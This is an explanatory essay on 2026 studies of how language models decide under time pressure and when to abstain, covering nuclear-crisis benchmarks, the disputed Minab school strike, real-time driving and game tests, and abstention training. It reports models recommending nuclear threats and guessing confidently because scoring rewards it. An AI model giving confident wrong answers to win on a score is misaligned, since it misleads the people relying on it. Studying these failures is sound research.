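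*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by specialists in international relations. It varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, Baidu's ERNIE chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use least often, in 8% of its answers, and Zhipu's GLM most often, in 23%. Most of GLM's nuclear choices were threats. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when they were advising North Korea.

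All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, which is the more worrying result for anyone who would consult such a model in a hurry. Some disagreement was to be expected, because the researchers ran the models at a setting that makes answers vary and shuffled the options each time. But an adviser with time for one question would get one answer with a confident rationale, and no sign that the next run might recommend something else. Asking five times takes very little time and would at least reveal the disagreement.

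Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues point out that models may still shape the assessments and options those humans receive.

### The disputed strike at Minab

Something like this may have happened with conventional weapons, though the facts are in dispute. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, killing 123 children by one count. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* relays a Bloomberg report in which unnamed officials blamed outdated intelligence, less time to finalise targets, and staff who relied too heavily on AI, especially Palantir's Maven Smart System. The staff had apparently expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information.

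Palantir denied that its software was to blame, Hindustan Times reports, and said it was not responsible for the accuracy of the data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* adds that the available reporting doesn't establish that an AI system chose the school as a target. An analyst had reportedly noticed changes at the site in 2019, but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. If that is right, a person with more time might have found the note, or might have trusted the same database. The Pentagon opened its inquiry in March and has not released the full findings.

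## Language models that must decide while the world moves

Jensen and colleagues asked their models written questions about nuclear crises, and nothing in those crises changed while a model composed its answer. Most tests of language models work this way. A model gets a description or picture of a situation, reasons for as long as its settings allow, and returns an action. The test program updates the situation only after the model answers, so a model that takes two minutes can score the same as one that takes two seconds.

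### Tests that stop the clock

Researchers have good reasons to pause the environment while a model decides. Program code, mathematics problems and most office software do not change while the user thinks. Pausing also lets researchers compare the quality of decisions without the results depending on how busy a company's servers were. But in a paused test, deliberating has no downside, and Good's theorem guarantees that more evidence is worth having only under that condition.

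*Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) measures the effect of pausing by having models play 100 small computer games that can run live, slowed down or paused. In one game, the player types a code on a keyboard whose keys keep moving. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 9% of the games live, 57% when they ran 64 times slower, and 75% when they froze between each screenshot and the model's next action. The model could do most of these tasks, but not at full speed. More reasoning made little difference on the live games. Moving from a low to a very high reasoning setting raised its pass rate there from 8% to 9%, compared with 58% to 66% on versions of the games that wait for the player.

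Training a system in a world that pauses while it deliberates can also teach it to be slow. In *Engagement Process*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a simple learning program to choose among five levels of deliberation before each task, where the deeper levels were slower and more accurate. One copy, trained with deliberation taking no time, picked the slowest level in 94% of tasks. Once deliberation took time, it missed the deadline in 79% of them. A copy trained with deliberation taking time picked the slowest level in 21% of tasks and missed no deadlines. It succeeded in 47% of tasks, compared with 16% for the first copy. This is a toy problem with made-up success rates, but any system rewarded in a world that pauses while it deliberates has the same incentive to be slow.

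### Thirty-six routes through a simulated city

*RT-SAFE* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on steering a delivery agent along 36 routes through simulated city streets. The models were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.6, a vision version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and Inkling, from Thinking Machines Lab. At each step the model received the agent's camera view and text about its position and recent actions. It then chose to move up to four metres, turn, or wait up to three seconds. The streets contained pedestrians, vehicles, traffic signals, and hazards such as patches of oil. A run counted as safe only if the agent reached its destination without any collision, hazard or traffic violation.

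In the paused mode, the simulator stopped while the model decided, and in the running mode it never stopped. Each model attempted every route in both modes, in the most crowded version of the streets and at its default reasoning setting. The researchers then repeated the running mode with each model at the highest reasoning setting they tested. Each column of the table covers 288 runs.

| | Paused | Running | Running, highest reasoning |
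|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination | 91.3% | 94.1% | 94.8% |
| Reached it without a safety event | 19.8% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Collisions per run | 3.3 | 40.7 | 62.0 |
| Collisions while acting | 3.3 | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| Collisions while thinking | 0 | 34.3 | 56.1 |
| Hazards touched per run | 1.35 | 1.79 | 1.90 |
| Runs ended by hitting a vehicle | 25 | 17 | 14 |

Collisions rose twelvefold when the world kept moving while the model thought, and 84% of them happened during that thinking. If the test had recorded only arrivals, the moving world would have seemed slightly easier. The agent stands still while the model thinks, unlike the Uber car in Tempe, which kept moving while its software withheld braking.

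The models took about 5 to 43 seconds per decision and made about 60 decisions per run. Multiplying response time by number of decisions gives an average of about 19 minutes of thinking per run, compared with no more than about three minutes of moving, turning and waiting. Every model had roughly 1.5 to 3 collisions per minute of thinking, so the collision count mostly measures how long the agent stood in the street. Grok 4.6 had one of the lowest collision counts in the paused world, at 2.7 per run, but the highest in the running world, at 78.4, because it took 38 seconds per decision.

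Collisions during the agent's own actions also nearly doubled. Xu and colleagues attribute this to outdated images, since a path that was clear in the image may have a pedestrian in it half a minute later.

Two features of the test inflate the twelvefold rise in collisions. The simulator does not limit how often it counts a contact, so one pedestrian pressing against the agent can add several collisions. The pedestrians also follow scripts, whereas real ones would often step around a machine that was standing still. Collisions with vehicles, the most serious kind, fell from 25 to 17 when the world kept moving while the model decided. The rise is therefore mostly in bumps, and does not show that a slow model is twelve times as likely to hurt someone.

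The researchers also gave the models different instructions in the two modes. In the running mode, they warned the model that longer reasoning and longer movements meant more exposure, and told it to prefer safer actions when the scene was busy. The models responded with shorter moves. Four-metre moves fell from 33% of their choices to 15%, and decisions per run rose from 46 to 60. Each extra decision added another pause to think, so advice intended to make the agent safer may have exposed it to more collisions. This can explain only part of the gap, because the extra decisions, at 19 seconds each, add about four minutes of thinking, or seven to eight collisions out of 34.

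More reasoning improved individual decisions. Claude Fable 5.1 advanced 1.69 metres per decision at its default setting and 1.88 at its highest, and collisions while acting fell from 5.4 to 4.2 per run. But its response time rose from 6 seconds to 52, and collisions while thinking rose from 13.6 to 60.7 per run.

The lowest reasoning setting wasn't always the safest either. Claude Sonnet 5 had 38 collisions per run at its lowest setting, 21 at the middle one and 47 at the highest. At the lowest setting it answered in 3.5 seconds but walked into things 24 times per run. Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol also did best at the middle setting, while the other five models did best at the lowest. In the earlier sensor example, the best number of readings similarly depended on how much each one added to the loss. Some of these differences may be noise. When Xu and colleagues repeated eight of the routes with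 different pedestrians and traffic, DeepSeek's average varied between repeats by about 19 collisions, though Sol's varied by only about 2.

### When the best answers arrive late

In the simulated streets, the expected number of collisions rose steadily with every second of thinking. In other settings, a delay does no harm until a deadline, after which the answer is useless. In automated laboratories, for example, some chemical reactions must stop after 35 seconds whether or not a model has decided what to do next.

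Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026), in *Late but Valuable*, tested Claude Haiku 5.5 on simulated laboratory samples. The model saw a few noisy measurements of each sample and decided whether to accept or reject it. Accepting a good sample earned 1, accepting a bad one lost 1, and rejecting earned nothing. Because the researchers wrote the process that generated the samples, they could calculate the exact probability p that a sample was good. The expected value of accepting is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, apart from a tiny handling charge. The researchers scored the model by its *decision regret*, the average amount by which the expected value of its choice fell short of that of the best available choice.

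With time ignored, Haiku's regret across 1,200 decisions was 0.268 when it answered directly and 0.057 when it reasoned first. Much of the gain came from fewer needless requests to continue working on the sample, an option the model had even though the schedule left no room for it. These requests accounted for 0.189 of the regret when it answered directly and 0.043 when it reasoned first. Part of the benefit of reasoning was therefore that the model took into account that no time was left. Higher reasoning settings took longer and brought no detectable further improvement.

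The researchers then imposed deadlines. If an answer came late, the system rejected the sample by default, so an answer had value only if it came on time and differed from "reject". With a deadline of 2.1 seconds, the thinking mode answered 45% of a new set of 1,200 decisions on time. Those answers gained an average of 0.051 over rejecting, while the late ones would have gained 0.251. In 96% of the on-time answers, the model had not used its reasoning at all, although the setting allowed it to. It took longest on the samples where its answer made the most difference, so the deadline discarded those answers.

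This misleads anyone who measures speed and quality separately. Suppose a model's answers gain 0.2 on average and half of them arrive in time. Multiplying the two figures predicts a gain of 0.1 per decision. But if the on-time answers gain 0.05 and the late ones 0.35, the average is still 0.2, while the system receives only half of 0.05, or 0.025. In general, if a share t of the answers arrives in time, the prediction is too high by

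t(1 − t)(average gain of late answers − average gain of on-time answers),

which in this example is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.075.

In the experiment, multiplying the separate measurements gave a predicted gain of 0.047 per decision for thinking, nearly the same as for answering directly. Thinking actually gained 0.023, less than half of what answering directly gained. When the researchers repeated the test on 300 new decisions, the prediction was again too high, but thinking came out slightly ahead, by a margin that chance could explain. The evidence that separate measurements overstate the value of thinking is therefore stronger than the evidence that Haiku should skip it at this deadline.

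The researchers detected neither effect for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Its regret was 0.062 without reasoning and 0.047 with it, and a longer deadline did not clearly increase the advantage of reasoning. Sonnet's answers without reasoning were already about as good as Haiku's with reasoning, though on different samples, so Sonnet may have had little to gain.

The best model also changed with the deadline. In a further comparison, Sonnet's fast mode delivered the largest gain at 2.1 seconds, 0.284 per decision. Claude Opus 5.5, which reasoned first, delivered only 0.047 because most of its answers were late. It would have gained 0.454 if the system had waited for all of them. With a paid option for faster output, Opus was the best choice at deadlines of 4 seconds or longer.

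Answers arrive even later when the server is busy. On a single graphics processor running the small open model Qwen3-8B, raising the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 56 tripled the total output but halved the speed of each answer. In thinking mode, the share of answers that met a 45-second deadline fell from 79% to 1.4%. A company that tracked only total output would have seen an improvement. Waymo's remote staff had the same queue problem.

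An exact calculation would outperform any language model on these invented decisions. The study also doesn't show whether Haiku was slow because it was reasoning usefully or because the samples were difficult, since it thought longer on harder samples.

### The 400-millisecond conveyor

The remedy for a poor result depends on whether the decisions were late or wrong. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a way to measure lateness and decision quality separately in *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*. They worked with a small neural network that reads short descriptions of the scene but is not a language model. It learned to play part of the shooting game *Doom* by imitating a scripted "teacher" with access to the enemies' exact positions.

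The researchers tested the teacher twice, once at full speed and once with a delay. Before each action, the delayed teacher sent a request to the network's server, waited for the reply and ignored it. It therefore had a similar delay to the network but still made the teacher's decisions. The full-speed teacher hit with 95.5% of its shots, the delayed teacher with 86.8% and the network with 80.0%. Waiting accounted for 8.7 points of the network's loss and worse decisions for 6.8. When the researchers repeated the test on a computer that ran the game more smoothly, the loss from waiting disappeared, but the network still lost 5.6 points from worse decisions.

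The network typically needed only about two milliseconds per decision, far less than the 29 milliseconds between steps of the game. A common shortcut is to count delay in whole game steps. By that method, the delay should have had almost no effect, and the network should have hit with 98.6% of its shots. In live play on the same games, it hit with 83.8%. Occasional long delays, which an average response time hides, caused part of the shortfall.

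In *Doom*, the previous action continues until a late decision arrives, so a short delay does only a little harm. The researchers built a second simulation in which a late decision is useless. Parts on a conveyor belt pass a camera and reach a gate 400 milliseconds later. If no decision has arrived by then, the part goes through, whether or not it is defective.

One experiment tested a perfect decider and a trained network with added delays of various lengths. With delays of up to 380 milliseconds, the perfect decider's loss stayed at 0.03 per part. With no added delay, the network's loss was 0.84 higher, and it let through 11.2% of the defective parts. From 400 milliseconds, every decision was late, so both systems passed every part and lost 7.52 per part, regardless of how good their decisions were. For the network, meeting the deadline reduced its loss by about eight times as much as making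 perfect decisions would have.

Some decisions were late even at delays shorter than the nominal deadline, though. With added delays of 340 to 370 milliseconds, the network missed the deadline for 6% to 13% of parts when the researchers ran four simulations at once on the same computer, but for well under 1% when they ran one at a time. Random variation of up to 50 milliseconds made even the perfect decider late for 30% of parts at a delay of 360 milliseconds. If a designer sets a time limit from the average delay, the system will regularly miss it.

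### Learning how long to think

One remedy is to let a system choose how long to deliberate before each decision. In *Finding the Time to Think*, Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) tried this with game-playing programs that search through possible future moves. The longer such a program searches, the better its move, but the game continues while it searches.

The researchers left the search program unchanged and trained a small network to choose how long each search should run. In *Pac-Man*, *Tetris* and *Snake*, the network could choose one, two, three or four frames, and a quick reflex policy played until the search finished. Making this choice takes a tiny fraction of the time a search takes, so it adds almost no delay.

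| Game | Best fixed search time | Learned search time |
|---|---|---|
| *Pac-Man* (score) | 2,149 | 2,370 |
| *Tetris* (score) | 27.6 | 45.6 |
| *Snake* (score) | 14.9 | 16.5 |
| Speed Hex (expected score per game) | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Speed Go (expected score per game) | 0.51 | 0.59 |

In the last two games, the board stays still but each player has limited time on a clock. The network also beat hand-written rules for dividing up that time.

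In *Pac-Man* it chose a short search when a ghost was close and a long one when the ghosts were far away, which responds to the harm of waiting. In *Tetris* it chose a short search on a nearly empty board, where almost any placement will do, and a longer one on a crowded board, which responds to the value of further thought. These are the two quantities in the stopping problem.

The search programs had a perfect model of their games, and the researchers knew in advance how long each search would take. A language model on a street has neither advantage. The results also depended heavily on which version of the search program the researchers started with.

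Li and colleagues tried a simpler version with language models. They gave Qwen3-8B difficult mathematics problems, each with a limit on the answer's length in tokens, the chunks of text that a model produces one at a time. They trained the model by rewarding it only when its answer was correct and within the limit. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, the trained model met both conditions 73% of the time. A copy rewarded only for correct answers did so 28% of the time, mostly because it wrote too much. When length was ignored, the two models were similarly accurate, at 77% and 79%. The method worked, but the prompt stated the limit, and a mathematics problem does not change while the model works on it.

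### Pairing a fast model with a slow one

Another approach is to let a fast model act while a slower one thinks. In the simplest version, which Barazandeh and colleagues tested, the system requests answers from a fast mode and a thinking mode at once and uses the thinking mode's answer if it arrives in time. In a replay of recorded answers, this gained 0.0077 per decision over the better single mode at each deadline, but cost 1.78 times as much as the thinking mode alone. In a live test at the two shortest deadlines, the gain might have been due to chance.

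Asking for both answers every time is wasteful if the quick one is usually right. *System Switch* (Bailo, 2026) therefore had a fast model play *Doom* and called in a slower reasoning model only when the fast one was unsure or seemed stuck. The first test used 600 written questions about what to do next, with no time limit. The fast model agreed with a rule-based expert on 56% of them, and the reasoning model agreed with the expert on 69%. When the reasoning model took over the 30% of questions on which the fast model was least confident, agreement rose to 75%.

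This depended on the fast model being less confident when it was wrong. Two of the most accurate fast models were almost as confident when wrong as when right, and handing over their least confident answers worked no better than handing over answers at random. Bailo also chose the best pairing on the same questions used to measure it. With separate games for choosing and measuring, the advantage over random handovers was 13 percentage points, and it fell to 8 when the order of the answer options was shuffled.

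In live play, the pair never reached the exit. In the main versions of the system, the reasoner typically took 9 to 29 seconds per thought, so its plans were based on views of the game that were that old. Bailo had told the reasoner that some doors need keys, and it began to treat ordinary doors as locked. Its plan failed at a closed door 25 times, and in 17 of those cases it concluded that it lacked a key.

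Bailo also replaced the reasoner with a fixed command to explore whenever the fast model got into difficulty. This avoided the reasoner's delay, covered just as much of the map and opened slightly more doors, but the player died about twice as often, 2.7 times per game against 1.3. With only three games for each version, the difference in deaths may be chance.

GPT-6 Astra found a similar solution when Aggarwal and Welleck allowed it to write code. It wrote scripts that watched the screen and acted between its responses. In the game with the moving keyboard, the script located each key and clicked it within 200 milliseconds. The model still thought slowly, but it did its thinking before it had to act. The model's pass rate on the live games rose from 9% to 31%.

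### Training with the clock running

The pairs above combine models that learned in paused worlds. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, in versions of the games *Frogger* and *Snake* that do not pause. They measured time in tokens so that the result wouldn't depend on the computer's speed. The game advanced after every 50 to 400 tokens, whether or not the model had chosen an action.

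They changed ordinary training in three ways. First, the model practised in the moving game. Second, each new state of the game entered the model's text as soon as it occurred, even in the middle of reasoning, so the model could revise an outdated plan. Third, the game started slowly and sped up during training. The table shows the average reward in *Snake* as they added each change (higher is better).

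| Training | Game moves every 200 tokens | Every 50 tokens | Every 50 tokens, unfamiliar task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paused game | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Moving game | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Plus new states during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Plus gradual speeding up | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

The model trained in a paused game was nearly useless in a moving one, and practice in the moving game made the largest difference. Giving the model new information while it reasoned helped most at the slower speed, probably because a model with 50 tokens between moves has little reasoning to revise. Even at the highest speed, the model trained in the moving game did at least as well as a copy that acted without any reasoning, so it had not simply learned to stop thinking.

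Schneider and colleagues compared their model with AgileThinker, a pair in which one process reasons continuously and another acts on the unfinished reasoning. On unfamiliar tasks, averaged over all speeds, their model earned 83% of the reward and AgileThinker 18%. But they built AgileThinker from the model trained in a paused game, so the comparison favours their approach. Their method has so far worked on one small model in two simple games, and each training run targeted a particular speed.

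Shin and colleagues also retrained their *Doom* network on situations it had reached in live play, paired with the teacher's choice in each one. In a test on 100 new games, with the same delays imposed on the network and the teacher, retraining reduced the loss due to worse decisions from 5.8 to 2.8 percentage points. The loss due to waiting stayed the same, because this retraining doesn't make the network answer sooner.

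The test closest to a real street is by Xu and colleagues, who trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, in their simulated city. It learned first from recordings of a planning program that had access to hidden information, such as each pedestrian's speed, and then from recordings of its own attempts. On unfamiliar maps, the trained model had 2.0 collisions per 100 metres, compared with 17.8 for the same model without training, and it reached its destination in 87.5% of runs instead of 25%. Both versions had a fixed delay of three seconds, so the gain came from better choices. These were the least crowded streets, with 32 runs for each version, and the trained model still averaged 1.6 collisions per run.

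A second copy, which learned only to imitate the planning program, hesitated badly. At crossings with signals, it gave waiting only a slightly higher probability than walking. When it always took the most probable action, it sometimes waited at the kerb indefinitely, and it reached its destination in only 34% of runs. When it picked actions at random according to their probabilities, it reached its destination in 87.5% of runs, and its collisions fell from 7.2 to 5.3 per run.

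## Language models that answer when they should abstain

In the simulated streets and laboratories, a model that thought for too long did worse because of the delay. When asked a factual question, a model can usually *abstain*, which means replying "I don't know" or passing the question to someone else when the chance of being wrong is too high. Language models have rarely done this, largely because of how developers score and train them.

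### Why a guess scores better than "I don't know"

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three tries it gave three different dates, all wrong. They compare the model to a student taking an exam where a blank and a wrong answer both earn zero, so a guess can only help. A random guess at a birthday is right about once in 365 times, so a model that guesses at 1,000 unknown birthdays scores about three points more than a model that abstains. It also gives about 997 false dates without losing any points.

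When a test gives no credit for "I don't know", the best guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining, whatever the test-taker believes, because at least one possible answer has some chance of being right. The argument depends on that grading rule, so Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used tests and found that nine follow it. The tenth, WildBench, may give "I don't know" fewer points than a passable answer with factual errors.

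Training adds to the problem. A model first learns by predicting text, and some facts appear in that text too rarely to learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the theory predicts that a model at this stage will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Later training could teach the model to abstain on those questions. But in the usual form of reinforcement learning on checkable problems, a right answer gets a reward of 1 and anything else gets 0, and training makes rewarded answers more likely. The model learns to guess because a guess is sometimes rewarded and "I don't know" never is.

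The 2026 version of *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly, got 20.8% wrong and abstained on the rest. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and got 76.8% wrong. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers puts o4-mini first, although it was wrong more than three times as often. When the prompt told both models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher, 21.8% against 20.2%, so its lower score in the ordinary test came from abstaining.

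### What a penalty changes

Suppose a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 9. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9,

which is above zero only when p is more than 0.9. This is the action threshold again, with 9 as the loss from acting wrongly and 1 as the loss from holding back wrongly. For any threshold t, the penalty that produces it is t/(1 − t), so a penalty of 1 gives 50% and a penalty of 3 gives 75%.

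Suppose a model takes a test of 100 questions and is 95% likely to be right on 60 of them and 50% likely to be right on the other 40. If it answers everything, it gets 77 right and 23 wrong on average. If it abstains on the 40 uncertain questions, it gets 57 right and 3 wrong. Answering everything therefore scores higher when only correct answers count. If each wrong answer also loses 9 points, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, answering everything scores −130 and abstaining on the uncertain questions scores 30.

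Kalai and colleagues propose adding such a rule to existing tests and stating it in every question, as some school exams do, so that a model can adjust to it. The rule gives a model an incentive to abstain when it is unsure, but *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which trains models to follow a requested threshold, points out that the rule does not ensure that a model estimates its probability of success accurately.

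### Training a model to abstain

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, first tested whether warning models of a penalty for wrong answers was enough to make them abstain when unsure. They put questions from school mathematics, medical exams and graduate-level science to 11 leading models of the time. The prompts allowed the models to abstain, stated a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 for a wrong answer, and asked them to maximise their expected score. Whatever the penalty, the models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. With a penalty of 100, a model should answer only when it is more than 99% likely to be right. One that answers everything and gets 10% wrong loses about nine points per question on average.

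Their remedy, Reinforced Hesitation, changes the training reward from two values to three: 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer, where λ is the penalty. They trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on logic puzzles in which some people always lie and others always tell the truth. The copy trained with no penalty answered nearly everything and got about 15% wrong. Copies trained with penalties of 1, 2 or 5 abstained on 5% to 10% of the easy puzzles and 60% to 95% of the hard ones, and gave far fewer wrong answers.

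With a penalty of 10, the model abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles about 80 steps into training, but on 10% by step 300. With a penalty of 20, it ended up abstaining on everything. One likely reason is that a model at the start of training is not right often enough for any answer to be worth the risk, and if it stops answering, it gets no reward to learn from.

They repeated the experiment with a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on harder mathematics problems.

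| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | Almost none |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | About 6% |
| 10 | About 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

The small penalty removed nearly half the errors and lost one percentage point of right answers. Raising it to 10 removed another 3.5 points of errors but lost about 25 points of right answers, or about seven right answers lost for each error removed. The higher penalty is worth using only if a wrong answer does more than seven times as much harm as a right answer does good.

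These totals do not show how training reduced the errors. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) separates three effects of training: the model may withhold answers that would have been wrong, correct wrong answers, or get questions wrong that it previously got right. Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 answers wrong before training. Afterward, it withholds 20 answers, 14 of which would have been wrong, corrects 4 others, and gets 2 wrong that it previously got right. It now gives 30 − 14 − 4 + 2 = 14 wrong answers out of 80, or 17.5%. Part of that improvement comes from better answers rather than from abstaining.

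Each copy in the mathematics experiment had learned one fixed level of caution. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model on varying penalties and stated the current penalty in the prompt. Its abstention rate changed by only 8 points across the range of penalties, compared with 34 for the separately trained copies.

### Passing the question on

A larger system can also use an abstention as a signal to pass a question on. In the paper's cascading method, each question goes first to the most cautious copy and, after each abstention, to the next most cautious, ending with the copy that always answers. This method answered 90.0% of the mathematics problems correctly, with an average of 1.58 queries per problem. Taking the most common of 16 answers from the copy trained without a penalty raised accuracy to 91.05%, but used about ten times as many queries.

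The last step in the chain, a copy that always answers, is the weakest. Without it, the system got 88.5% of questions right and 6.9% wrong, and left 4.6% unanswered. Adding it raised right answers by 1.4 percentage points and wrong ones by 3.1, so it was wrong about two times in three on the questions that every cautious copy had declined. A designer who wants reliable answers should stop the chain earlier or end it with a human expert, though a person at the end can become a bottleneck, as Waymo's remote staff did in the blackout.

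The other method, self-cascading, reruns the same model whenever it abstains, since its reasoning varies from one attempt to the next. On the logic puzzles, the copy trained with a penalty of 1 went from 77.5% right to 92.5% with up to 64 attempts. Abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%, and the remaining share, mostly wrong answers, rose from 3% to 7%. Rerunning the model turned about four-fifths of the abstentions into right answers and one-fifth into errors. The method suits puzzles whose answers are easy to check, but it is a poor one where errors are serious, because the system stops as soon as any attempt produces an answer.

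### What newer models do with a stated penalty

Models tested in 2026 abstain more readily, at least on obscure facts. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes a February test of four models, again on SimpleQA. All four abstained more as the stated penalty rose. But with penalties of 3 and 9, each still scored below zero, so all would have done better to abstain on every question.

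The same experiment shows why developers have had little reason to fix this. As a simple added check, the model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Score with stated penalty of 1 | Score with penalty and check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
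| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check reduced errors in every model but also lowered accuracy, so a company competing on accuracy would leave it out. Once the test had a stated penalty, the check improved every score.

Later models show the same gap between accuracy and reliability. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall, penalises wrong guesses. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists Gemini 4 Carbon first with a score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable had the highest accuracy, at 68%, and would have come first if wrong answers carried no penalty.

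A model can also estimate its confidence and then fail to use it. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models kept answering under high penalties even when their stated confidence implied they should abstain. Telling them to use that confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

Frequent abstention does not show that a model is following the threshold it was given. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of small open models and found that they were reacting to the wording of the prompt. With the threshold fixed at 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it.

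In another test, Moon gave the models the probability as well as the rule. A model told that its answer has a 70% chance of being right should give it when the threshold is 50% and withhold it when the threshold is 90%. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the models averaged 0.037. Ordinary software can apply the threshold consistently, but it still needs a good estimate of the probability. When Moon fitted an adjustment to the estimates on one set of questions and applied it to another, the result at a 75% threshold was worse than adding the line about abstaining. These were small models, so larger ones may follow a stated threshold better.

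Guessing is riskier when a model controls a robot, because the robot acts on the guess. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six models on 6,069 pairs of images and instructions that a robot should not carry out as given. The models abstained 41.3% of the time when the object in the instruction was missing from the scene, but only 2.6% of the time when the instruction could refer to more than one object. The paper suggests that extra reasoning may lead a model to come up with a plausible workaround when it should do nothing.

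### How reasoning can produce false certainty

The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that reasoning lowered error rates in a test of 950 conversations on law, research, medicine and programming. But models that reasoned more also wrote longer answers with more claims, which gave them more chances to be wrong.

*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) provides the stronger evidence that deliberation can itself cause overconfidence. The researchers studied models that sort text into two classes, such as harmful and harmless messages, and compared each model's performance when it answered directly and when it reasoned first. They measured how many harmful messages a model catches when it may wrongly flag only 1% of the harmless ones. The model gives each message a score between 0 and 1, and the tester raises the cut-off until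 only 1% of the harmless messages score above it.

A made-up example with 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless messages shows how a more accurate model can do worse on this measure.

| | Answers directly | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages above a cut-off of 0.5 | 70 | 80 |
| Harmless messages above a cut-off of 0.5 | 60 | 40 |
| Accuracy at that cut-off | 91.8% | 94.5% |
| Cut-off that leaves 10 harmless messages flagged | 0.90 | 0.998 |
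| Harmful messages above that cut-off | 40 | 14 |

The reasoning model makes fewer mistakes, but it gives its mistakes scores like 0.99, the same as its correct answers. To remove the false alarms, the tester has to set the cut-off so high that most of the real cases fall below it too. Most of the direct model's mistakes score 0.6 or 0.7, so a moderate cut-off removes them.

For a version of Llama-3-8B trained to detect harmful text, reasoning raised accuracy from 76.9% to 80.6%. But with false alarms limited to 1%, the model caught 13.8% of harmful text with reasoning and 40.0% without it. The gap narrowed as the researchers allowed more false alarms.

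They also stopped the reasoning after each word or word fragment and recorded the model's current probability that the message was unsafe. For one harmless message, which asked for a script for a one-minute video about making money with AI tools, the probability began at 9%. The model then reasoned that the topic might attract people vulnerable to scams, and by the end the probability was 99%. It had received no new information about the message and was elaborating on its own reasoning, much as the later missile reports in Petrov's bunker all came from the same satellite. Kahneman and Klein noted that a consistent story similarly raises people's confidence.

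The average probability across all false alarms also rose steadily during reasoning, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers selected cases where the model ended with a wrongly high probability, so most of them had to rise or start high. Comparing the two modes on the same messages avoids this problem.

The score was the probability that the model would write "unsafe" as its verdict after reasoning. If the reasoning concludes that the text is unsafe, that word is almost certain to follow, whether or not the conclusion is sound. When the researchers instead asked the models to state their confidence as a number, reasoning helped slightly in QwQ-32B, the model they report, raising the share of harmful text caught from 10.0% to 15.5%. Word probabilities caught more in both cases, 30.6% without reasoning and 16.8% with it.

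Reasoning did better on questions about Covid. QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of unsupported answers with reasoning and 26.6% without, because it made few false alarms on those questions. Averaging the two modes' scores caught 79.2%. Chegini and colleagues acknowledge testing a limited set of models and tasks. The models were open and much weaker than the best systems of late 2026. The results show that a model can become more accurate and harder to correct at the same time, but not how often this happens in the newest models.

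### People with a wrong adviser

An AI system that always answers can also make its users less willing to abstain. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) report five experiments with 3,132 people. Each person got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose these questions because the model got them wrong almost every time.

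In the first experiment, people without the model declined to answer 36% of the time, and people who could consult it declined 6%. In a repeat of the experiment, the figures were 44% and 3%. Across the groups with no money at stake, 27.5% of answers were right without the model and 9.2% with it. People who could consult the model therefore missed some questions that they would have got right on their own.

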